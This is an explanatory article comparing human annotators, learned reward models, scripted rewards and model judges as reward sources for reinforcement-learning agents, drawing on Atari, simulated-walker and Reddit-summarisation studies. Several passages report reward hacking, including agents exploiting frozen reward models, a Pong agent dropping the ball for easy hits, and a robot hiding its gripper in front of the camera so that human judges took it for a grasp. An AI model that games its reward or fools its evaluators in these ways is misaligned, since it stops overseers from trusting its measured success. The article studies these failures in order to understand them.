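# Human annotators and automatic reward functions as sources of reward for agents on open-ended tasks

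## What a reward is and who can supply it

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that observes its surroundings and acts on them, by trial and error. The agent receives a number for its behaviour, called the reward, and the training algorithm makes behaviour with a high reward more frequent. In chess, the rules supply the reward, which is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Most tasks people give each other have no such rule. "Tidy the table" and "draft the report" are open-ended tasks, meaning that they have many acceptable solutions and no complete written test of success. The reward for these tasks has to come from elsewhere. One source is professional annotators, who are hired and instructed to judge what the agent did. They include trained raters and experts in the task's field, but not anonymous crowd workers or the agent's own users. The other source is an automatic reward, which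 a computer calculates without a person looking at the attempt.

Take the instruction "put the cup near me", spoken to an agent that moves about a simulated house. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes it as a function from the state of the environment to a probability for each possible action, and training consists in changing that function. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt: what the agent saw, did and said between hearing the instruction and stopping. The aim of training is the policy π with the largest expected total reward,

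$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

where τ is a trajectory of T steps, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and the action at step t, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Whatever the designer cares about has to pass through r. For a thermostat, one of Lambert's examples, that is easy: the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. For the cup it is not.

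### Why the cup is hard to code

A programmer might first try code that reads the final positions of the cup and the person and gives a reward of 1 if they are less than half a metre apart. This is a scripted reward, which is hand-written code that checks the state of the environment or the output. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), by DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team, uses a nearly identical instruction as its opening example and lists the many complications such a check would have to handle, even for so small a request.

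People may say "bring my mug over here" or "could I have that within reach?", and the code that computes the reward must map every phrasing to the right object and the right place. Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018) point out in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* that this in effect requires a full interpreter of the language of instructions. In one of their tests, in a grid world of coloured blocks, they avoided the problem by generating the instructions from a small formal grammar that allowed 990 of them. By contrast, for *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), the DeepMind team recorded pairs of people playing in a simulated house called the Playhouse, one giving instructions and the other carrying them out. Just under three years of play time yielded 778,808 distinct instructions.

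An instruction can also have several valid outcomes. The cup may end up on the side table, on the arm of the chair or in the person's hand. Bahdanau and colleagues illustrate the same difficulty with four quite different arrangements that all satisfy "build an L-like shape from red blocks". The L can lie anywhere and point any way, and the blue blocks do not matter.

"Near" has no agreed boundary. A threshold of half a metre is a guess, and it would accept a cup half a metre behind the person's back. Bahdanau and colleagues defined "above" on their grid as the square immediately above, a choice they describe as arbitrary. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022) notes the same problem with a scripted "lift" task, where somebody must decide how high counts as lifted and whether that height should depend on the object.

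To write an automatic reward function, a programmer needs access to the relevant facts about the environment, such as where a cup is. A research simulator can provide these facts, but most other environments do not. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent that plays three-dimensional video games from the screen. In research environments, the team's checks read the true state. Commercial games generally don't expose it, so the checks look for on-screen text, pixel colours or particular keystrokes instead. Where no such clue exists, human raters watch the video.

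The DeepMind team concluded that programming reward functions for the Playhouse was not feasible, because the range of interactions was too large and unpredictable and success was often ambiguous or subjective. Yet *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues, 2019) names an automatic test of success as a condition for applying instruction-following agents more broadly.

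### Who sets the standard, who judges, who checks

The phrase "human or automatic" conflates three questions: who defines success, who or what judges each attempt, and who checks the judge. People can fill any of these roles without filling the others. For example, the programmer with the half-metre rule defined success by hand, but a machine then applies the rule a million times. Five arrangements recur in the literature, and they differ in which of these roles people fill.

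| Arrangement | Who defines success | Who or what judges each attempt | Who can check the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person scores each attempt | The annotator, within the written instructions | The annotator | Other annotators who rate the same attempt |
| Reward model trained on labels | The annotators who supplied the labels | A trained network | Annotators, on attempts kept out of its training |
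| Scripted reward | The programmer | The code | People who watch a sample of attempts |
| Model judge | The author of the prompt, together with the model's earlier training | A general language or vision-language model | People who label a sample of attempts |
| Expert rubric applied by a model | The expert who writes the criteria | A general model, one criterion at a time | Experts who grade the same outputs |

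When a person scores every attempt, the same person holds the standard and applies it, so nothing is lost between the two. But Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) observed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that this is too expensive for agents that need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice.

Their answer was a reward model, a network that learns from a limited set of human judgements to predict what people would say. The training algorithm then queries the network instead of people. The words "human" and "automatic" fit this case worst. The reward is automatic by definition, because no person looks at the attempt when the reward arrives, but its standard comes from people. If the annotators took "near" to mean "within arm's reach", the network will too, to the extent that it learned the pattern. Some writers use "reward model" more loosely. *From Approximation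 to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, includes models trained on labels from annotators, experts, other AI systems or automatic verifiers. When another AI system supplies the labels, the human standard comes less directly, through whatever instructions that system had.

A model judge doesn't require labels. The designer gives a general model the trajectory and a prompt such as "did the agent put the cup near the person?", and the model returns a score. In one part of the SIMA 2 work, Google's Gemini models both propose the tasks and score the attempts, so people do very little of either. The team also collected human verdicts on recorded play, partly to calibrate its reward models.

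A rubric splits the verdict into weighted criteria written for one task. For the cup, it might give 5 points if the person can reach the cup without getting up and 3 if the cup is upright, and take off 2 if the agent knocked something over. An agent that delivered the cup within reach but on its side would score 5 out of 8. The expert decides what matters and how much, and the model only has to judge whether each item holds. Lambert reprints a rubric for a museum curator's request for five obscure artefacts. Some of its ten items are nearly mechanical (exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period), while others, such as whether the answer conveys intrigue, leave the model about as much discretion as a bare prompt would. He also reprints prompts that ask a language model to write the criteria itself, so the use of a rubric doesn't prove that an expert set the standard.

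### Learning a reward from comparisons

Reward models usually learn from preference labels, judgements that one of two behaviours is better. Christiano and colleagues found that in some domains people give comparisons more easily than absolute scores. "How near is this cup, from 1 to 10?" is an awkward question; "which of these two is better?" is less so. To turn such answers into a number, nearly everyone uses a model that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each behaviour has a hidden score r, and that the chance of an annotator preferring A to B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

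$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and the probability for the higher score approaches 100% as the gap widens. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points between two players predicts who will win.

Suppose 100 annotators watch two attempts. In A, the cup is on the arm of the person's chair, and in B it is on the floor a step away. Eighty prefer A. The formula yields 0.8 when the gap $r_A - r_B$ equals ln(80/20), about 1.39. Another 100 annotators compare B with C, where the cup is on a low table two steps away, and 60 prefer B, so $r_B - r_C$ is ln(60/40), about 0.41. Adding the gaps puts A ahead of C by 1.79, so the model predicts that about 86% of annotators would prefer A to C, even though nobody has compared that pair. If C scores 0, B scores 0.41 and A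 scores 1.79. Adding ten to all three scores would change no prediction, so A's score shows only that it ranks above the others, not that the cup is near.

In practice, a network computes the scores from the trajectories and is trained to minimise the average of −ln P over the labels, where P is the probability the network gave to the annotator's choice. When A scores 1.39 higher than B, each of the 80 majority labels contributes 0.22 to the loss and each of the 20 minority labels contributes 1.61, and no other gap gives a lower average. For agents, Christiano and colleagues add up the predicted reward over every step of a clip one to two seconds long and put the sums into the formula. They also assume that a person answers at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes at a steady rate even on easy pairs, and this keeps any predicted preference below 95%.

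The formula is convenient but relies on strong assumptions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists them: preferences are transitive, a single number captures them, only the difference between scores matters, and it makes no difference who the annotator is. The guide adds that these assumptions often fail in practice. In the cup example, the 20 dissenters may have thought the arm of a chair was a bad place for a full cup, rather than made a mistake. The fitted gap is 1.39 whether the labels came from one standard applied with some noise or from two standards applied without noise. In both cases, an agent trained on the result will put cups on the arms of chairs.

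### How a judge goes wrong

Any judge, human or not, can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a failure that earns the reward, such as a cup left half a metre behind the person's back. A false negative is a success that doesn't earn it, such as a cup placed in the person's outstretched hand when the code checks only tables. Overall accuracy can hide both. If 90 of 100 attempts fail, a judge that always answers "failure" is right 90% of the time but is useless because it never recognises a success. Careful studies therefore report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on true successes and the accuracy on true failures. This judge's balanced accuracy is 50%. The human annotators in *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* came close to 90% by that measure on a set of reference episodes.

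Where there are no reference answers, researchers use inter-annotator agreement instead, which is how often independent annotators give the same judgement. The raw percentage overstates reliability when one answer is much more common than the others. Two annotators who each pass nine attempts in ten at random would agree 82% of the time, so a chance-corrected score for 91% agreement would be only 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Low agreement also limits what any agent can score. In *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024), which describes SIMA 2's predecessor, human players scored only 60% on a set of game tasks when judged the same way as the agent, which scored 34%. Much of the human shortfall reflects hard tasks and strict criteria, but the paper notes that 100% may be out of reach for anyone because the judges disagree on the more ambiguous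 tasks.

Averaging more ratings reduces random errors but not errors that the raters share. The SIMA 2 team collects five independent ratings per video. If each rater were right nine times in ten and their mistakes were unrelated, a majority of five would be right about 99 times in 100. But if all five wrongly read the instructions as saying that the floor counts as "near", the majority would be wrong too. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data are "high-noise and low-bias", while labels from a model are the reverse, so asking the same model judge five times mostly repeats one opinion.

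Reward hacking occurs when an agent raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. It can happen when an agent is trained on a reward with systematic false positives. Christiano and colleagues described the problem, without using the term, for a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. Under the half-metre rule, an agent might learn to drag the person's chair towards the cup, and the code would give it full reward every time. Occasional false positives matter less on a static set of recordings than in training, where the policy moves towards whatever is rewarded and the errors become more frequent. How much damage this does depends on the kind of error. Learned rewards have the same weakness. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls their judgements "local" because they are useful only for behaviour close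 to what the annotators have seen, so somebody has to collect more labels as the policy changes.

### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison of people and programs as sources of reward would train two agents that differ only in the source. Both agents need the same tasks, learning algorithm and starting policy. The starting policy matters because an agent that already moves competently can learn from a reward that a beginner would never reach. The final measure of success should not have been used to train either reward or as a reward itself, since that would give one agent an unfair advantage.

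Bahdanau and colleagues trained two agents with the same algorithm on the same block tasks. One received a scripted reward, and the other received its reward from a model that had learned from examples of completed instructions. The agent with the learned reward did better until the scripted agent was given an additional training objective, which put the scripted agent ahead by 99.9% to 99.5%. However, they measured success with the scripted reward itself, which favours the scripted agent. This makes the learned reward's good result more convincing, but the experiment could not have revealed a flaw in the script.

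The 2022 Playhouse study has the opposite strength, because people gave the final verdict on both agents. They watched recordings of each agent in 162 scenarios drawn from earlier sessions between people and agents, and marked every attempt as a success or a failure. But the agent with scripted rewards practised on only six scripted tasks, while the agent with the learned reward practised on the wide range of things people had asked for, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the reward's source from the effect of broader training.

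There is hardly any fully neutral way to compare rewards on open-ended tasks. Comparisons usually fall back on human judgments, which are biased towards rewards learned from human labels, especially when the same annotators provide both the labels and the judgments under the same instructions. Using new annotators and unseen tasks reduces this bias.

Much of the evidence comes from recorded trajectories rather than from training agents, which takes far more resources. Researchers record a few hundred trajectories, have both people and a program judge them, and count how often the judgments agree. This count is informative about the program as a judge of those recordings, but it doesn't show whether an agent trained with the program's judgments would improve. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that even a reward model that compares trajectories well, as it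 was trained to do, may still produce a poor policy when used to train an agent.

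## Simulated walkers: crowd labels against a hand-written reward

Simulated robots and old video games suit a fair comparison better than the Playhouse does because they come with a reward already written. Researchers can hide that reward from an agent, train the agent on people's preference labels instead, and then use the hidden reward to score it against an agent trained on the reward directly. Most of these experiments add a third agent, which learns from synthetic labels that a program makes by choosing whichever of two clips has the higher hidden reward. The human and synthetic labels then differ only in their source.

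### Robots and games in 2017

Christiano and colleagues collected human labels for eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. Contractors read one or two sentences about a task, then watched pairs of clips and picked the better clip in each pair. An average pair took them three to five seconds. Each robotics task used 700 labels and each game used 5,500, which took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 labels cost about $36, compared with about $25 for the computing in one Atari run.

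Human labels were usually slightly less useful than synthetic ones. On the simulated robots, a human label was worth between half a synthetic label and a whole one, depending on the task. In most games, human labels did as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. The suggested causes were labeling mistakes, differing standards among contractors, and uneven labeling rates, which left too many labels covering the same few situations.

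Human feedback worked better than the automatic reward on two tasks. The instructions for Ant, a simulated robot, told contractors to prefer clips in which it stood upright, and their labels clearly beat the synthetic ones. The programmed reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful. In Enduro, a racing game, an agent that tries random moves rarely overtakes another car, so the game's score gives it little to learn from. Contractors tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, and the resulting agent outperformed one trained with the same algorithm on the score. Rewarding steps towards a goal in this way is known as reward shaping.

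With human labels, however, the agent failed at Qbert, in which the player hops around changing the colour of blocks. It never got past the first level, perhaps because clips of under two seconds are hard to follow. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* lists Breakout as a failure too.

These wins and losses are less reliable than they look. Every human result comes from a single training run, while the other results average three or five runs, and one of the researchers supplied the labels for two of the robotics tasks. The team also removed the penalties for large motor torques from the programmed rewards, because a person watching a video cannot see torque. That was sensible, but it means the comparison leaves out something only a program can measure.

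### Label noise and reward hacking in Atari games

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues repeated the comparison on nine games with a different learning algorithm. Their agents first imitated an expert's recorded play and then improved with up to 6,800 labels, about nine hours of work at the paper's rate of 750 an hour. Human labels did better than synthetic ones only in Beamrider, about equally well in most games, and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

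Random mistakes explain only part of this. The contractors mislabelled between 5% and 10% of the pairs. When the researchers added mistakes at similar rates to the synthetic labels, performance hardly fell in most games. It did fall in Montezuma's Revenge, which gives points so rarely that few labels carry any information.

The contractors' consistent preferences did more harm, although this kind of reward shaping had helped in Enduro a year earlier. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball and making an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down clips in which the character died, a penalty the game's score does not include, and the agent became passive. They also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, which trapped it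 in repetitive movements that made no progress.

In Q*bert (also written Qbert), the reward model trained on human labels showed an early sign of a different weakness. Over short clips, it failed to distinguish covering one tile from covering two, which the model trained on synthetic labels could do. Both models tracked the score well over longer stretches of play, so missing this detail mattered little there.

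To test what happens when labelling stops, the same team froze reward models from successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agents found behaviour that the frozen model overvalued, and the predicted reward climbed while the game score collapsed. During normal training, annotators could mark such behaviour down once it became common, and no hack lasted. Christiano and colleagues had seen a milder case when they collected all their labels at the start. One Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to endless rallies.

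### Fifty people for every pair

Most research on learning from preferences uses synthetic labels because they are free. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) asked whether these results hold when people provide the labels. They used the walker, a simulated two-legged body from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection of control tasks. The suite provides a hand-written reward for each of the walker's three tasks (stand, walk and run).

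For each task, the researchers trained one agent on the hand-written reward, one on synthetic labels and one on labels from a crowd. Training lasted 500,000 steps. The first 10,000 were the same for all agents, with 1,000 steps of random movement followed by 9,000 of exploration without a task. Labelling followed in ten rounds, 20,000 steps apart, with the last at step 190,000. In each round, the researchers selected the 200 pairs of clips on which several copies of the reward model disagreed most, and 50 people judged every pair. Participants could prefer either clip, call a tie or answer "cannot tell". The majority answer became the label, and the researchers discarded pairs with a "cannot tell" majority, at most 27 in a round. The reward model learned from 100 of the remaining pairs per round, or 1,000 over the run.

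The 2,033 participants gave an average of 138 judgements each, about 280,000 in all. That is a lot of human effort for such a simple body. Christiano and colleagues had trained each of their robots on 700 judgements.

The study reports normalised returns, which compare an agent with the one trained directly on the hand-written reward:

$$\text{NR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{R_t^{\text{labels}}}{R_t^{\text{reward}}}$$

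Both values of R are scores under the hand-written reward at the same point t in training, and T is the number of training steps. A value of 1 means that the agent trained on labels matched the reference agent, which was trained on the hand-written reward, though both may have done the task badly. For example, the runner trained on crowd labels scored 1.01 after one round of labels, when the reference agent had hardly learned to run.

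| Stage of training | Labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first round | Crowd | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| | Synthetic | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Average up to the last round | Crowd | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| | Synthetic | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Average after the last round | Crowd | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| | Synthetic | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

On all three tasks, crowd labels give better results than the hand-written reward at first but worse results by the end. The final gap is large for standing (0.35), moderate for walking (0.11) and small for running (0.07). Individual runs vary by about 0.03 to 0.05, so the result for standing is fairly solid and the one for running is less certain. The crowd's early lead calls for more caution, because the paper gives no spread for the first-round figures and the two kinds of label are practically level when averaged over all the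 steps up to the last round.

### Why people might help early

The comparison is cleanest in the first round, because all agents had behaved identically until then and the crowd and the program labelled the same pairs. Their labels matched on only 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. Yet the difference in performance between agents trained on the two kinds of label was smallest for running, so crowd labels evidently did not have to match the program's for agents to perform as well.

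Metcalf and colleagues attribute the early lead to ties. At this stage the clips show a body thrashing on the ground. If the hand-written reward gives one clip 3.1 points and the other 3.0, the synthetic labeller prefers the first, just as it would if the scores were 300 and 3. Most people would judge the two clips equally bad. In training, a tie pulls the two predicted rewards together, while a forced choice pushes them apart and so teaches the reward model a difference that hardly exists. The synthetic labeller returned no ties in the first round. This explanation is plausible, but nobody tested it, for instance by letting the synthetic labeller call close pairs a tie.

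### Why their labels might lose value later

According to the paper, people guide an agent well while its behaviour is crude, but less well once the clips look alike. Early on, one walker may be flat on its back while the other is halfway up, and anyone can choose the better one. Later, both are upright and stepping forward, and they differ only slightly in speed or torso height. The hand-written reward function computes these differences exactly, but a person watching two short videos may not see them. Human labels therefore become less precise as the behaviour improves, which is when the agent needs finer corrections.

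The walking results fit this account best. Crowd and synthetic labels agreed less in the last two rounds, about when the two agents' performance began to diverge, and by the last round ties were as common as preferences. The lost distinction between one tile and two in Q*bert also supports this account.

This explanation fits standing badly, although standing has by far the largest gap. Agreement across the three tasks rose during training, from about 0.1 to 0.45 on Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected measure for many raters. If the clips had become indistinguishable, people would be expected to disagree more or call more ties. For standing, people agreed strongly on most pairs by the eighth round, and ties kept falling. But standing also had the lowest match with the synthetic labels over the whole of training. Since people agreed with each other and not with the program, they were probably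 not guessing. They may have been applying a different standard of good standing or sharing a mistake, like the contractors who preferred hitting the ball to scoring, and taking the majority of 50 votes wouldn't correct either.

Another doubt is that the gap opened after step 190,000, when the labels had stopped and each agent went on training for another 310,000 steps against a fixed reward model. Ibarz and colleagues had shown that training against a fixed reward model can go badly. The reward models trained on synthetic labels were also fixed and held up much better, so the labels must have mattered somehow. But the experiment doesn't show whether an eleventh or twelfth round of crowd labels would have closed part of the gap.

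### Keeping only the clear cases

To deal with possibly unreliable labels, Metcalf and colleagues tried keeping only the pairs on which people agreed most, but this did worse than random selection on two tasks and about the same on the third. They used the first round's labels to train one agent on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement, one on the 100 with the lowest and one on 100 chosen at random. The high-agreement labels gave 0.55 for standing, 0.56 for walking and 1.08 for running, compared with 0.66, 0.87 and 1.01 for random selection. The low-agreement labels did worst on all three tasks, at 0.44, 0.49 and 0.87.

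Agreement therefore carries some information about quality, but selecting for it seems to discard something useful. The pairs everybody agrees on may be the ones with an obvious answer, and the reward model would learn nothing from them about less obvious comparisons. However, the test provides no evidence about the later rounds, when the crowd fell behind.

*CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead intervenes before the labelling. It learns which clips people can tell apart and asks mainly about pairs that differ clearly, so annotators waste less time on pairs they would have to skip. On the walking task, with a scripted teacher that skips unclear pairs, its agents averaged returns of 796 and 817 at two skip rates, against 830 for an agent trained on the actual reward. A competing method reached 789 and 795, so the advantage is slight. The script based its labels on the same reward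 used to score the agents, so these results provide little evidence about whether human labels would stay useful late in training.

### What the score leaves out

Metcalf and colleagues scored the finished agents with the same function that had produced the synthetic labels, which biases the comparison much as it did in Bahdanau and colleagues' block tasks. Wherever people's judgments of good walking differ from the function's scores, the difference counts against the human labels, even if the people are right.

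A hand-written reward can be wrong. In *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), a walker trained on the Control Suite's hand-written reward reached the maximum score while walking on one leg. Another walker learned to use both legs from 200 comparisons made by the researchers. This is a demonstration rather than a measurement, because the people who gave the labels also judged the gait. But the one-legged walker's normalised return would be close to perfect, so the two-legged walker could not score noticeably higher.

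The crowd's standard was incomplete too. Metcalf and colleagues noticed that the "walk" their agent had learned from people was a run, with both feet off the ground at once. They had borrowed the instructions for this task from Christiano and colleagues, who told contractors to look first at whether the centre of the body moved to the right and then, in a near tie, at how high it was. A good run satisfies both criteria, so the participants may have done exactly what they were asked, in which case the instructions were at fault. Having new judges watch the trained agents would have helped to settle which reward taught the better walk, but the study scored the agents only with the hand-written function.

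The participants were anonymous workers on an internal crowd platform, not professional annotators. They were in 46 countries, had to be able to read English, and could stop whenever they liked. Trained raters might see differences between two competent walkers that a casual viewer misses, or they might be no better at judging speed by eye. The contractors in the Atari experiments were closer to professional annotators, and their mistakes show that hiring and instructing people is not enough to make them apply the same standard as a program.

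The larger limit is that standing, walking and running are not open-ended tasks here, because a complete formula for success existed before anyone collected a label. Judged by that formula, the synthetic labels contained no errors, whereas labels from a script for "tidy the table" would contain many. The late gap is evidence of how closely people can reproduce a known numerical target, and it probably overstates how well a program would do on a task whose target nobody can write down.

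One of the 2017 experiments, which taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, is closer to that situation. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the training took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward by hand, a short formula based on backward rotation with a bonus for height. The robot trained on it did flip, but they found the result "a lot less elegant". They were comparing it with a robot trained on their own labels, and they offered no blind comparison. The same post reports a case in which human judgement failed. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its gripper between the object and the camera, and the people watching took this for a grasp until the researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help them judge depth.

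## Text summaries: a word-overlap score, hired labellers and a model's labels

Summarising is more open-ended than walking, because nobody has a formula for a good summary. Researchers have rewarded summarisers with a word-overlap score and with preference labels from people or a language model. The two main studies drew on the same collection of Reddit posts, which makes their results easier to compare.

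### ROUGE

The usual automatic score for summaries is ROUGE, short for Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation. According to *ROUGE* (2004), it counts the words, word pairs and word sequences that a summary shares with "ideal" summaries by people. In its simplest form, with one human summary as the reference, the score is

$$\text{ROUGE-}n=\frac{\text{runs of } n \text{ words shared with the reference}}{\text{runs of } n \text{ words in the reference}}$$

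Suppose the reference is "My dog bit the neighbour's cat", and two programs each offer a summary of the same post.

| Summary | Single words shared | Pairs of neighbouring words shared |
|---|---|---|
| "The neighbour's cat bit my dog" | 6 of 6 | 3 of 5 |
| "Our dog sank its teeth into next door's cat" | 2 of 6 | 0 of 5 |

The summary that gets the event backwards has a perfect score on single words, and the accurate one scores 33%.

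ROUGE is meant for evaluation, but software can compute it instantly, so several groups have also used it as a reward to train summarisers. A person has to write the reference summary, but the scoring is then automatic. The weakness is that ROUGE measures overlap with one person's wording, so a good summary of the post that uses different words can score low.

### How OpenAI hired and trained its labellers

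In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) compared ROUGE with a reward model trained on people's choices. They used 123,169 Reddit posts that each included a short summary by the poster. About two thirds of the posts concerned relationships.

In an earlier project, labellers liked summaries that copied sentences from the post, and the researchers thought many of the results were poor. The 2020 team therefore compared many summaries themselves before writing any instructions, and discussed their disagreements with a few early hires. They then recruited labellers through Upwork, a freelancing platform, and two labelling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. New labellers did paid training on a shared set of pairs, and sometimes learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept those who were fast enough and agreed with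 the researchers often enough.

Before seeing the post, a labeller wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post would miss. The labeller then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how confident they were. Between 10% and 20% of each person's questions came from a shared pool so that the team could compare labellers. The researchers also answered questions in a chat room, held office hours and video calls, and dismissed the weakest performers. The labellers made 64,832 comparisons, which took them thousands of hours.

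Two labellers agreed on 72% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. On a subset that the researchers also labelled, the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time and with the labellers 77% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. So the labellers had learned to match the researchers' judgments about as well as the researchers matched each other's. When researchers discussed a pair first, their agreement rose to about 95%. Some of the disagreement must have come from details that one of them had overlooked, although discussion also pushes people towards a common answer.

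Labellers also disagreed about what matters in a summary. In one post, a bride without a mother worried that shopping for a dress would make her cry and offend her future mother-in-law, and she was having trouble with her bridal party. One summary covered both problems but falsely claimed she had said she had doubts about trying on dresses. Another was accurate but mentioned only her fear of crying and causing offence, leaving out most of the post. Four labellers chose the first summary and three the second. A larger majority wouldn't settle how much accuracy to give up for coverage.

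Taking the majority of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team bought only one label for most pairs so that it could cover more pairs. Discarding low-confidence labels made the reward model worse, and excluding the labellers who agreed least with others didn't help. Metcalf and colleagues later found that keeping only the clear cases brought no gain with their walkers either.

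### How well ROUGE predicted people's choices

Stiennon and colleagues measured how often several methods chose the same summary from a pair as a labeller did. Both summaries came from the same model, so a method couldn't do well just by recognising the better model. Two of the models had only learned to imitate Reddit users' summaries, and another had done this and then trained against the reward model. Sizes are in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network.

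| Method of choosing | Imitation model, 1.3 billion | Imitation model, 6.7 billion | Model trained on the learned reward, 6.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another labeller | 69% | 71% | 60% |
| Reward model (6.7 billion) | 71% | 70% | 62% |
| ROUGE | 58% | 57% | 50% |
| The longer summary | 54% | 57% | 56% |
| The summary that copies more of the post | 58% | 56% | 53% |

ROUGE was hardly better than choosing the longer summary, and on the best model's output it did no better than chance. A plausible reason is that weak summaries often miss the topic altogether, which word counts can detect, while good summaries differ in whether they get the details right. Labellers also agreed less on the best model's summaries, though the 60% agreement rate has a standard error of six percentage points. With the walkers, by contrast, the hand-written reward could still separate two good performances when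 people no longer could.

The reward model detected some errors that ROUGE misses. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, much as in the dog and cat example, the larger reward model scored the original higher about 97% of the time. It also generalized to news articles, which it had never trained on. It agreed with labellers on those 66.5% of the time, compared with 66.9% agreement between labellers.

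### What happened when summaries were optimised

The team also tested each score as a target. They had the smaller imitation model write up to 2,048 summaries of a post, then kept the one with the highest ROUGE score and the one with the highest reward model score. Labellers compared these with the Reddit users' own summaries. Quality peaked earlier and at a substantially lower level with ROUGE than with the reward model, and then fell faster.

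This procedure selects among summaries without training a model. For the reward models, the team found that selection and reinforcement learning gave similar quality at the same average reward, but they did not report the same check for ROUGE. The result is therefore good evidence that ROUGE is a poor target, but weaker evidence of how badly an agent trained on it would perform.

For the reward model the team did run reinforcement learning. The reward for summary y of post x was

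$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\,\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

where r is the reward model's score, π is the policy in training and π₀ is the imitation model it started from. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the kind of text the reward model knows. With β at 0.05, the value in the main runs, a summary that has become twenty times as probable as it was at the start loses 0.05 × ln 20, or about 0.15.

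Labellers preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an imitation model ten times as large. The 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries were longer, which labellers tended to like, but after a correction for length they were still preferred about 65% of the time. The judges came from the same labelling operation that had supplied the training labels, which favours the reward model. But ROUGE did much worse, and the researchers agreed with the judges about as often as the judges agreed with each other.

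The learned reward also made mistakes. On posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people aren't asking for advice, the smaller reward model usually gave a higher score to a summary with "What should I do?" added to the end, probably because many of its training posts were about relationships. The larger model made this mistake only a quarter of the time. Under heavy optimisation, an earlier version of the reward model eventually gave higher scores to summaries that people liked less.

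### Labels from a language model

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, replaced the labellers with a general language model, Google's PaLM 2 Large, and kept the rest of the process much the same. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, and RLAIF for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Besides the Reddit summaries, the study covered helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue, with human preference data from the AI company Anthropic.

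The best prompt for summaries gave instructions on coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, then the post and the two candidate summaries. The model first wrote out its reasons. The researchers then took the probabilities it gave to "1" and "2" as the next piece of text and rescaled them to add up to one. Because the order of the candidates affected the answer, they repeated the procedure with the candidates swapped and averaged the results. If the model gives summary A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, the label is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. A reward model can learn directly from such a label, which retains some of the labelling model's uncertainty.

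The averaging mattered because PaLM 2 Large chose the same position both times on 18% of pairs, nearly always the first. PaLM 2 Extra-Small, the smallest version, chose the same position both times on 56% of pairs.

With this prompt, the large model's choice matched the human label on 78.0% of the summary pairs. The best agreement was 69.1% for helpful dialogue and 72.1% for harmless dialogue. Worked examples in the prompt didn't help with summaries, and eight of them reduced agreement to 69.8%. Sampling sixteen lines of reasoning and averaging the verdicts also lowered agreement, to between 72.8% and 76.2%, although pooling three human labels had brought a clear gain.

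Lee and colleagues compared the 78% with the 73–77% agreement among people in the 2020 study and concluded that the model did well. The figures are not directly comparable, because the 78% covers only pairs on which the human labeller was highly confident, while the 2020 figures also include doubtful pairs. People would presumably agree more often if those pairs were excluded.

### A tie between the two policies

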